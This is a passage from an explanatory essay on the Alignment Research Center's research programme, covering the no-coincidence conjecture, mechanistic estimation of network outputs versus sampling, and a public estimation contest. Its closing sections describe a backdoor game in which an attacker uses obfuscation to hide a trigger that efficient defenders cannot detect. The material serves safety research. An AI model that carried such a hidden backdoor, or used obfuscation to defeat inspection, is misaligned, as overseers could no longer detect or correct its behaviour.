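
### What would refute it?

Refuting the conjecture would require showing that every efficient checker either misses a zero-avoiding circuit or accepts more than 1 per cent of random circuits. Describing a family of circuits and proving that they are all zero-avoiding would not be enough, because a checker could accept that proof as advice. A reader of *A computational no-coincidence principle* concluded that nobody could ever prove a counterexample. Neyman replied that someone might still show that each checker misses some circuit without identifying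 which one.

Refuting the conjecture would be very hard. In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Glauber De Bona points out that if the conjecture is false, then NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP, so a refutation would settle the most famous open problem in computer science. He leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. He also shows that, under an extra assumption about translating one problem into another, the 99 per cent could be raised arbitrarily close to its maximum, though the checker might be much slower.

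Proving the conjecture looks no easier. Neyman thinks that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit is zero-avoiding by luck. Somebody could still find a checker that seems to work.

ARC might not learn what it wants to know even from a definite answer. The conjecture could be true because of a checker whose advice doesn't describe any structure. Similarly, when ARC tried the idea on a simpler problem, counting triangles in random graphs, the principle held, but for a fairly uninteresting reason. The conjecture could also be false because of a few strange circuits that training would never produce. Neyman nevertheless writes that a refutation might cause ARC to lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense, and to change direction.

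### From circuits to neural networks

Random circuits are useful here because we can say what would be a coincidence for them. To do the same for neural networks, we need networks that scramble their inputs as thoroughly. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which untrained networks with random weights do this. Each layer in these networks takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to each sum.

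Their main theorem concerns two inputs that are not multiples of each other. In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, the correlation between the two outputs shrinks exponentially towards zero with depth if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve. If a nonlinear activation function has any other average, the correlation doesn't shrink to zero.

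Suppose two inputs have uncorrelated sums at some layer. If the activation function has average m and average square s, their correlation at the next layer is m²/s, which is zero only if m is zero. The common activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so its average is positive, and m²/s is 1/π, or about 0.32. The correlation rises to 0.49 and then 0.60 over the next two layers and keeps rising towards 1, so a deep network of this kind gives nearly the same output for every input. If we subtract ReLU's average of about 0.40, the correlation falls instead. A correlation of 0.5 drops to 0.43, then 0.36, and continues towards zero. The S-shaped function tanh already averages zero, so it needs no shift.

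Dunbar and Aaronson propose these networks as a setting for ARC's conjecture because they are closer than reversible circuits to the systems people want to understand. Their version uses a tanh network with n inputs and n outputs. The supposedly rare property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of +1s and −1s gives an output whose values are all negative. They take no position on whether this version is true.

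As stated, however, the property is not rare. Each input has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving n negative outputs, so on average one of the 2ⁿ inputs does so. If the outputs for different inputs were independent, about 37 per cent of random networks would have no such input, and so would have the property by chance. No checker could accept all of these while rejecting 99 per cent of random networks. Looking at only half of the outputs would avoid the problem, because a random network would then have about 2^(n/2) all-negative cases on average.

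The theorem has other limits. It relies on an approximation that omits small corrections for wide networks. It also shows only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, whereas in random reversible circuits it is exponentially small. A network might have to be exponentially wide to match that.

### Counting surprise in bits

The checker in ARC's conjecture can only accept or not accept. For a real network, it would be more useful to know how much of the behaviour an explanation accounts for. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center proposed measuring this with what it calls surprise accounting:

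Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Both parts are measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The surprise of an explanation is the number of things in it that worked out by chance.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs. The upper half combines them through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. The lower half combines the same inputs through another seven gates, and a final gate joins the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

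With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could just as well have been FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. But the final gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying that it is an OR gate takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND gate, and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. ARC compares 15 places in the upper half with the corresponding places in the lower half. In the eight places closest to the inputs, exactly one of the two halves has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both halves have one or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each comparison. The pattern makes the results of the two halves slightly anticorrelated, which raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125.

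Finally, wherever the upper half has an AND gate, the lower half has an OR gate, and vice versa. These seven comparisons take 7 bits to specify. This swap, together with the NOT gates, makes the lower half the exact negation of the upper half. Any statement joined by OR to its own negation is TRUE, so no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
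|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by comparing its total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. They match here because ARC's researcher chose the upper half at random and then made the lower half its negation, which fixed the same 23 choices counted in the explanation. The explanations that total about 107 bits are partial, because they leave most of the coincidence unexplained.

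An explanation should be judged by its own length as well as by the surprise it leaves. A table of all 256 outputs would leave no surprise, but it would take 256 bits to write down, so it would be no better than having no explanation. For a network that has memorized a list of facts, though, a table might be the best explanation available. A complete explanation also doesn't have to be a proof. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect to do better than treating its output as random.

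The example also shows how a search for explanations could get stuck. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves only slightly more than that, although the full explanation depends on it. A search that kept only patterns that clearly helped right away could discard it and stay at 107 bits. This matters because ARC hoped in 2024 to find explanations of networks by gradient descent, which lowers the total surprise through many small adjustments.

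### Could a regularity hold for no reason?

One reader of ARC's post thought that the universe has so many chances to produce a coincidence that one will eventually happen by luck. Hilton, replying to another sceptic, counts the chances. About a thousand statements can be specified in 10 bits. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and ARC doesn't claim that those ten have reasons. It expects a reason only when a coincidence is too unlikely to be explained by the number of candidates. Zero-avoiding circuits are unlikely enough, as long as random circuits scramble like random permutations. Hilton says ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if a substantial share of random circuits turned out to be zero-avoiding.

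Another reader cited Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which says that for many simple programs, no explanation of what they do is shorter than running them. For example, a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follow a simple rule, might stop after exactly 100 steps. Nobody should expect an explanation for that, but the principle doesn't require one, because stopping after 100 steps isn't much of a coincidence. The reader's stronger point was that mathematicians mostly study questions they find beautiful or interesting. They may have found so many explanations because they choose questions that tend to have them.

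This weakens Christiano's appeal to the track record, because GPT-5.6's weights weren't chosen for their mathematical beauty. ARC has a little evidence that doesn't depend on mathematicians' taste. Neyman reports that when ARC generated small zero-avoiding circuits at random, the structure responsible was immediately obvious. He acknowledges that the question remains open for large circuits, where his belief rests mostly on the same intuition as Gowers's.

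The same sceptical reader brought up Gödel's result that some provable statements have only astronomically long proofs. ARC replied that a reason doesn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand heuristically why this happens, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. The reader still objected that any system of heuristic arguments would have blind spots of its own.

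But heuristic arguments also fail. In *A Mike's-Eye View*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) responds that whenever one does, there is a more sophisticated argument that would explain the failure. He considers the numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion, and asks how many have an even number of prime factors. By default, we assume that even and odd are equally likely and that the answers for different numbers are unrelated. Nobody has proved that they are unrelated. If they are related, ARC expects that somebody could explain why and that the estimator could take the explanation into account. This happened with Fermat's last theorem for cubes, where an algebraic identity corrected a completely wrong estimate.

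Taken alone, this reply makes the bet unfalsifiable, because however long people search without success, there could still be an explanation they haven't thought of. The computational conjecture is easier to falsify because it requires explanations to be short and quick to check. A zero-avoiding circuit whose only explanation was exponentially long would be a counterexample. But no proof or refutation is in sight, so the practical test is whether ARC can find explanations for surprising behaviour.

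ARC's search for such explanations has produced little so far. The same researcher admitted in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Christiano calls ARC's technical bet falsifiable, and a failed search would count against the programme. But it would not show that the explanations don't exist, because they might just be too hard to find.

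## Can an estimate read from the weights match random sampling?

Random sampling is hard to match. If we run a model on N random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. A model that outputs 1 on half its inputs and 0 on the rest has a variance of 1/4, so 10,000 runs give a typical error of half a percentage point. The formula holds however deep or complicated the model is, even if nobody understands it.

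### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center conjectured that a mechanistic estimate can always do about as well as this. It writes ε² for 1/N, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs. The first version of its matching sampling principle claims that every type of network has an estimator G, and that every setting of the weights θ has an explanation π, at most about as long as the weights themselves. For every ε, three conditions should hold:

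- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the model.
- The squared error of its estimate is at most ε² times the variance of the model's output.
- G is mechanistic.

This version has a loophole, because π could simply state the average output and G could copy it. To close it, ARC splits the model's input into a context c and a remainder x. The context is random, and G has to estimate the average output over x for whichever c comes up. With a 100-bit context there are about 10³⁰ different averages to estimate, far too many to list in an explanation of limited length, so π has to describe how the network works. The condition on the error becomes

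E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)],

where M(c, x) is the output of the network with weights θ. Both sides are averages over c, so G may be badly wrong for a few contexts if it is accurate enough for the others.

G also doesn't have to check that π is true. ARC considered requiring this, but it would multiply the time G needs by the number of weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical. ARC also thinks some true explanations can't be checked quickly. For instance, a training procedure might try many networks and keep one whose average output is unusually high by luck. An explanation could report this, but no short argument would confirm it.

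ARC believes the principle for a reason close to the no-coincidence principle. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits as input, and propagating averages through it gives an estimate of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference takes about 10,000 samples. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, the gap is far too large to be chance, so something about the circuit must explain it. Perhaps several gates share inputs, which makes their values correlated. Then π can describe the correlations, and G doesn't need to run the circuit.

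Or perhaps the output depends only on the first ten bits. These have 1,024 combinations, and 502 of them could easily give a 1 instead of 512. Nothing explains the ten missing 1s, so π can only contain the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. G can then get the exact answer by running the circuit once for each combination, which takes about a tenth of the runs that sampling needs just to detect the gap.

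The same circuit illustrates why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. If G has time for only 512 runs, it must estimate that half of the remaining 512 combinations give a 1. Its expected squared error is then 1/8,192, a quarter of the 1/2,048 expected from 512 random samples, but the circuit has no more structure for G to use.

ARC expects much larger gains on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each has a probability of one in a million. A catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the results. The principle doesn't guarantee gains like this, but ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every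 network would beat it on structured ones.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) call the conjecture bold in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. It would imply that, given a record of how training produced two chess-playing networks, we could estimate how often one beats the other without having them play. We would do this by reasoning about the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies.

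### What counts as mechanistic

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the third condition is informal and nobody can prove or refute the principle as it stands. ARC still considers its own understanding of the word clear enough to guide research.

The earlier network output 1 on all hundred inputs checked, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) puts the mechanistic estimate at 100/2ⁿ, not 1. Here n is the number of bits in an input, so for n = 100 the estimate is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. ARC believes that if the network outputs 1 on every input, a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator G can't return 1 until it receives that explanation.

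A mechanistic estimator may still run the model. For the circuit that depends on only ten of its 100 input bits, each run gave the output for 2⁹⁰ inputs at once, because the explanation had already shown that the other 90 bits don't matter. Sampling extends results to unchecked inputs without any such explanation. ARC describes this as inferring that a reason exists without learning anything about the reason. ARC's rule of thumb is that a method is mechanistic if it avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but ARC admits that this isn't entirely correct.

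### Random problems

Most of ARC's results so far concern problems in which everything is random. The random numbers that define the problem serve as the context. Because there are no trained weights, π has no learned structure to describe and can be empty. These results therefore test whether mechanistic estimates can match sampling, but not whether explanations exist or how much they help.

The first problem that ARC solved in this way was to estimate the chance that a random direction lies in all of k random half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which here passes through the origin. If we presume independence, the chance is 1/2ᵏ, but the half-spaces overlap by different amounts. For example, if the perpendiculars to two boundaries are 60 degrees apart, a third of all directions lie in both half-spaces, instead of a quarter.

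The Alignment Research Center accounts for these overlaps by adding the half-spaces one at a time. Its algorithm keeps a polynomial that approximates which directions lie in all the half-spaces added so far. It multiplies the polynomial by a function that is 1 inside the next half-space and 0 outside, then replaces the product with the closest polynomial of a fixed low degree. After the last half-space, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. More computation allows a higher degree, which makes the estimate more accurate.

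A similar method works for random 3-SAT, where the task is to estimate how many ways of setting the variables satisfy a random list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". For both problems, ARC's methods roughly match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

Estimating the permanent of a random matrix is easier when each entry is 1 or −1 with equal probability, because any two of the products that make up the permanent are then uncorrelated. The estimator can compute as many products as time allows and treat the others as averaging zero. In harder versions the products are correlated, and ARC's method is further behind sampling.

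### Averages layer by layer

These problems resemble at most a single layer of a network. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues reported results for whole networks with random weights, using multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of deep network. Each layer has n neurons, which apply ReLU to weighted sums of the previous layer's values. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The algorithm receives one network's weights and must estimate the network's average output over Gaussian inputs.

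Most theory of random networks averages over the weights instead. Here that average is zero, because the weights in the last layer are as likely to be negative as positive. But each network has its own average output, and the only way to find it without running the network is to calculate it from the weights.

The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, and K is the highest order of cumulant that it tracks. With K = 2, it is covariance propagation, which works as follows in a network:

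1. Start with the inputs, which all have average 0 and variance 1, and covariances of 0 with each other.
2. Calculate the averages and covariances of the first layer's weighted sums. If W is the matrix of weights, μ the list of averages and Σ the matrix of covariances, these are Wμ and WΣWᵀ. This step adds no error.
3. Treat each weighted sum as Gaussian, and calculate its average and variance after ReLU. For example, a sum with average 0 and variance 1 becomes a value with average 0.40 and variance 0.34.
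4. For each pair of different neurons, multiply the covariance of their sums by the probability that the first sum is positive, then by the probability that the second is. If both probabilities are 1/2, the covariance shrinks to a quarter.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the remaining hidden layers. Then apply step 2 with the final weights, and return the averages.

Setting the higher cumulants to zero is nearly right in a wide random network, because each weighted sum adds up many small contributions, but it is not exact after the first ReLU. Larger values of K correct some of the resulting error. Wu and colleagues find that, for a fixed depth, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows.

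Each increase in K also requires more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 averages, a covariance matrix with about 65,000 entries and nearly 17 million third-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues represent the highest-order cumulants more compactly when K is 3 or more, which reduces the running time by a factor of n, up to constants, without changing the answer.

They prove that the improved algorithm can reach a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling needs time of order n²/ε², because each run of the network takes about n² operations per layer. So for a fixed depth, the algorithm is faster by a factor of n, the network's width.

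The proof holds when ε² is at most of order 1/n². At width 256, that limit corresponds to the accuracy of about 65,000 samples, ignoring constant factors. The proof also assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it. The error in the theorem is an average over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network could be worse.

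### Two details that made the difference

ARC described cumulant propagation in 2022, but that version would not have matched sampling here. Wu and colleagues analysed where the errors came from, then added two details.

The shortcut in step 4 is accurate only when the correlation between two neurons is small. At width 256, a typical correlation between two weighted sums in the first layer is about 1/16. If both sums have variance 1, the shortcut gives a covariance of 0.0156 after ReLU, close to the correct value of 0.0159. For the covariance of a neuron with itself, which is its variance, the shortcut would give 0.25 instead of 0.34. Widening the network shrinks the first error but not the second. Step 3 therefore calculates the variances separately, and the higher-order versions do something similar for any cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once.

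When K is odd, the algorithm also tracks a single number that summarizes part of the next order. With K = 1, for example, it tracks the averages and the typical variance in each layer. Without that variance, it would have to assume that every weighted sum has variance 1.

To test whether these details matter, Wu and colleagues removed them and ran the algorithm again. The error no longer fell as the networks got wider, and the algorithm could not match sampling. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new goal of outperforming sampling led the researchers to these details.

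### How much it saves

A theorem about very wide networks doesn't guarantee anything at a particular width, so Wu and colleagues also tested the estimates on ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They compared the estimates with the true averages, which they approximated by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs.

For networks with 4 hidden layers of width 256, the best versions of the algorithm had lower error than random sampling at computing budgets spanning 7 orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched its error with less than 1/100 of the operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on random sampling by a factor of between 1 and 10. Results with GELU and tanh activations were similar to those with ReLU.

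The algorithm's advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. With one hidden layer the algorithm is exact, and with two hidden layers of width 256 it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four layers the factor was about 10 to 100. With eight layers the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly fit this. If so, doubling the depth could multiply the error by 8 for K = 3 and by 16 for K = 4, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse. Wu and colleagues believe a better algorithm could avoid this problem, but they don't have one. Nobody knows how to match sampling when the depth grows in proportion to the width, or when the width stays fixed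 and the required accuracy keeps increasing.

ARC also measures the savings in operations rather than running time. It acknowledges that its programs are often slower than sampling in practice, because it has not seriously tried to optimize them for real hardware. The published counts leave out some redundant operations that a better implementation could skip. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms.

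### Rare outputs

ARC is mainly interested in outputs too rare to find by sampling. To create such outputs, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that gives 1 if the weighted sum is greater than 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the sum exceeds 3, which varies between networks. They compared the K = 3 algorithm with 5,695 random samples, which take a similar number of operations.

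If an event has probability p, estimating p from N random samples gives an expected squared error of about p/N. Always guessing zero gives a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. With 5,695 samples, sampling is therefore worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The cumulant algorithm still had a relative error below 30 per cent at probabilities of about 1 in 570,000. It remained better than sampling and three other methods until the probability was close to 1 in 57 million.

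So an estimate from the weights can be fairly accurate about events that the same amount of sampling would almost certainly miss. But these events suit the method particularly well, because they lie in the tail of a roughly bell-shaped distribution and the algorithm starts from a bell curve and corrects it. The rare output of Hilton's 2032 model comes from a specific mechanism produced by training, which a few low-order cumulants might not capture.

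### The estimation contest

ARC followed the paper with a public contest to improve on these algorithms, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, which opened with a warm-up round in late May 2026. Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of every neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, limits the number of operations so that faster hardware gives no advantage. The score is the squared error multiplied by the fraction of that limit used, with a minimum set for the fraction, and the lowest score wins.

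Entrants may use any method, including sampling, although ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. ARC also encourages entrants to use language models, partly to find out whether they can make progress on a research problem with a clear measure of success.

The organizers have changed the network twice. Phase 1 began on 18 June with $50,000 in prizes, and its networks were four times as deep as those in the warm-up round, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Phase 2 offers another $100,000 and uses wider, shallower networks. The compute budget in every round allows about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

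| Networks | Width | Layers | Operations allowed | Layers ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment of Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | varied | 1/64 |
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 1/64 |

The contest has so far not gone as ARC expected. The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organizers changed the shape of the networks for Phase 2 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

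*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, relies on the entrants' own measurements, and its author compiled it with the help of a language model. One entrant found that the gain from ARC's K = 3 algorithm fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32 layers, where the algorithm was also unstable. The K = 4 version ran out of memory. The same entrant traced the K = 3 algorithm's problems to errors in the estimated averages, which pass from each layer to the next at nearly full size and so accumulate over all 32 layers.

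Calculations from the weights were still useful alongside sampling. One team used a quick calculation to identify neurons that are almost always off or almost always on, then used its samples for the uncertain ones. Another entry estimated the sixth layer's averages from the weights, then corrected its final estimate when the sampled averages were too high or too low. This reduced the variance by a factor of about 2.4. The entrant calculated that perfect estimates for the second-to-last layer would reduce it by a factor of 110, so more accurate mechanistic estimates could help a lot even if sampling is still needed.

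One of the best published entries, skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), is hard to classify. It runs each network on a fixed set of evenly spread input directions. Only the direction needs averaging, because doubling the input of these networks doubles the output. The entry scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling on the public test networks. The method uses no randomness, so it could pass as mechanistic by ARC's rule of thumb. But it uses the same directions for every network and treats them as representative of all the others, which is the kind of inference ARC wants to avoid.

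The entries at the top of the public leaderboard had errors roughly a hundred times lower than the best published ones, but the entrants had not explained how they work. Some may do worse on new networks. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, one participant pointed out that one entry used the same number of operations on every private test network but a varying number on the public ones, and suspected that the entrant had fitted it to the public networks. As of early October 2026, AIcrowd had not announced the final Phase 1 results, and Phase 2 was due to accept entries until 17 October.

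The Phase 1 outcome counts against ARC's expectation, but it fits what Wu and colleagues had found about depth. They conjecture that the error depends on the number of layers divided by the width, and that ratio was eight times higher in Phase 1 than in their main experiment. Phase 2 brings the ratio back to 1/64, where cumulant propagation has already beaten sampling. A mechanistic method that won Phase 2 would be an advance at that ratio, but it might still lose to sampling on networks as deep and narrow as those in Phase 1.

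## In what sense is the theory independent of architecture?

ARC's contest uses only multilayer perceptrons with random weights, as did the experiments before it. But in a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, Christiano states the conjecture behind them "for all problems", saying that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method as computing time grows. ARC's wording of the matching sampling principle helps explain how such a general claim fits with such specialized algorithms.

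### The order of the quantifiers

The principle in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* is general only in claiming that every architecture has a suitable estimator G. The algorithms for transformers and MLPs can be completely different. G can be designed specifically for transformers of a certain size, but the same G has to work for every setting of their weights. Each setting of the weights can have its own explanation π, which has to work at every level of accuracy ε.

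"Architecture" here means any family of functions with adjustable parameters, and ARC uses this generality to show that ε is almost unnecessary. For any architecture M, let M′ be the program that runs M on m random inputs and returns the average. One run of M′ takes as long as m runs of M, and the variance of its output is m times smaller. An estimator that does as well as a single run of M′ therefore does as well as m samples from M. The argument has a gap because each m gives a different architecture, which could have a different estimator, while the original principle requires a single estimator that works for every ε.

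*A Mike's-Eye View*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a weaker, average-case version, in which for any architecture and degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on average over random networks of that architecture. ARC's results on random networks are of this kind.

### One estimator for every architecture

A universal Turing machine is an idealized computer that can run any program. ARC treats it as an architecture, U, whose "weights" are the program. U stops every program after a million steps, so running time isn't an issue.

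For U, the principle implies that a single estimator can handle any program, given a suitable explanation. That estimator would then work for every other architecture too:

1. Take a network with architecture M and weights θ.
2. Write a program θ′ that contains θ and the instructions for running M. These instructions are the same for all weights, so θ′ is longer than θ by a fixed amount.
3. On every input, U running θ′ gives the same output as the network, so the two have the same average output.
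4. Give θ′ and an explanation of it to the estimator for U, and return its answer.

For example, if the weights take up a million bits and the instructions take up 10,000, the program is only 1 per cent longer than the weights, so the limit on the length of the explanation hardly changes. The step limit would have to be much higher for a modern network, which needs far more than a million operations per run.

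The order of the quantifiers therefore matters less than it first appears. U is itself an architecture, so if every architecture has an estimator, the estimator for U works for all of them, up to the limit on running time. But this follows only if the conjecture is true, and nobody has built an estimator for U.

ARC also considers a version in which the program is random and the estimator gets no explanation, and calls the resulting claim "arguably bold". Most random programs do nothing interesting, so an estimator with little time could be inaccurate on the interesting ones, but its allowed error shrinks as it gets more time. Suppose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and a particular program comes up once in 2²⁰ draws. If the estimator has time for 2³⁰ runs, the principle limits its average squared error to 2⁻³², so its error on that program can be at most 1/64. With enough time, it has to be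 accurate on every program, however sophisticated, and ARC expects that this would require a systematic search for structure.

### What the existing algorithms assume

Wu and colleagues' theorem assumes independent Gaussian weights, a large width and a fixed depth. Independent weights make each layer mix the previous layer's values independently of how those values arose, which keeps the correlations between different neurons small in a wide network.

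Wu and colleagues say that handling weights that are not independent or not Gaussian is an open problem. Dependence already causes difficulties in the half-space problem, which resembles a single layer. ARC believes it can handle perpendiculars drawn from a Gaussian distribution with one special direction, but has no solution for general Gaussian distributions.

Many practical architectures break the independence assumption by design, because they use the same weights repeatedly. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one step at a time and applies the same weights at each step. *Sample complexity bounds for categorical Markov random fields via Discrete Diffusions* (2026) gives a minimal example, in which the state at time t is

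h_t = ReLU(u·x_t + w·h_{t−1}).

Over three steps, this network uses u and w three times each, so it has six weight positions but only two free numbers. A convolutional network similarly applies one small filter at every position in an image.

Without the inputs and the ReLU, three steps with the same weight w would multiply the starting state by w³. If w is a standard Gaussian, the average square of w³ is 15, compared with 1 for the product of three independent weights. The effect is much weaker in a wide network over a few steps, because each value combines many weights. But the network still multiplies its state by the same matrix that helped to produce it, so correlations can build up from step to step, and the theorem no longer applies.

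*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) describes a related effect, in which shared weights correlate time steps that would be uncorrelated in a feedforward network. But like most theory of random networks, it averages over the weights.

ARC is mainly concerned that random RNNs are much more likely than random MLPs to contain interesting structure. It relates this to RNNs being Turing-complete, meaning that with the right weights they can run any program. Suppose a useful rule takes 100 bits to specify and the network has to apply it 50 times. A random RNN needs to contain the rule only once, which has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while a random MLP needs a separate copy in each of 50 layers, which has a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰.

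This difficulty is also why ARC is interested in random RNNs. It hopes that an estimator that works for random programs would also work for every program with no significantly shorter description. For a program with more structure, the explanation could be a shorter program that quickly reconstructs it, and the estimator could analyse the shorter program instead. If this works, solving the average case for a Turing-complete architecture such as RNNs would be a major step towards the full principle.

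As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a method that matches sampling on random transformers, convolutional networks or RNNs. Wu and colleagues cite Kuang and Lin's method for residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output, but that method tracks only averages and covariances.

| Architecture | Status as of October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wide random MLP of fixed depth | Proof for polynomial activation functions; successful experiments with ReLU |
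| Random MLP that is very deep or narrow | Open |
| Random convolutional network | Open; a possible shorter-term project, according to ARC in 2025 |
| Random transformer | Open; ARC suggested in 2026 that an outside academic could work on it |
| Random RNN | Open; ARC expects it to be much harder than the MLP |
| Universal Turing machine | Conjecture only |

### Weights that hide their structure

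The principle only requires an explanation to exist, but finding one in the finished weights might be impossible in practice. *A Mike's-Eye View* points out that most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program without changing what it does, is possible. It describes this as hiding everything except the program's input-output behaviour from any observer limited to polynomial time. If somebody scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless.

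*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the formal definition, which is somewhat weaker. It requires that if two circuits behave identically, no efficient observer can tell their scrambled versions apart. Cryptographers have constructed a scrambler that meets this definition from well-studied assumptions.

Obfuscation doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because the explanation of a scrambled program could be the original program. But it is a serious obstacle to any method that tries to find explanations for arbitrary weights.

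### The backdoor game

Christiano and colleagues make this obstacle precise with a game about backdoors. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a secret trigger. In the game, an attacker inserts a backdoor and a defender tries to notice when an input activates it:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that answers 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from this distribution determines the trigger.
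3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class as f. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to tell which.

The defender sees the function's full description. The trigger has to be random, or the attacker could hide the backdoor too easily. For example, if the attacker knew the trigger in advance, f could output 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else, and f* could output 1 on another random input instead. In both cases the defender would see a function with one special input and an unrelated input to judge.

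If the defender has unlimited computing time, its best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. That chance is either 1 minus a constant times the VC dimension times ε, or 1/2, whichever is larger.

The defender's winning strategy is to learn a new copy of the function from a limited number of random examples. Most samples miss the few inputs where f and f* differ, so the copy usually predicts f's output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the function's output. If the VC dimension is 10 and ε is one in a million, each copy uses about 200,000 examples, and the strategy fails at most about 0.015 per cent of the time.

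However, the general version of this strategy takes exponential time. A fast version exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. For circuits of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than tossing a coin, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

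In the proof, f is a scrambled circuit whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. To make f*, the attacker removes from the key whatever is needed to compute the answer on the trigger, stores the wrong answer for that input, and scrambles the result. A third circuit, with the same reduced key but the right answer stored, would behave exactly like f, so the scrambling makes the two indistinguishable. The third circuit differs from f* only in the stored answer, and without the full key, the right answer looks like a random bit. An efficient defender therefore can't tell f from f*.

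With unlimited time, the defender would almost always win this game, because f* differs from f on only one of 2ⁿ inputs. Using a neural network instead of a circuit doesn't avoid the problem, since a large enough network can compute any circuit.

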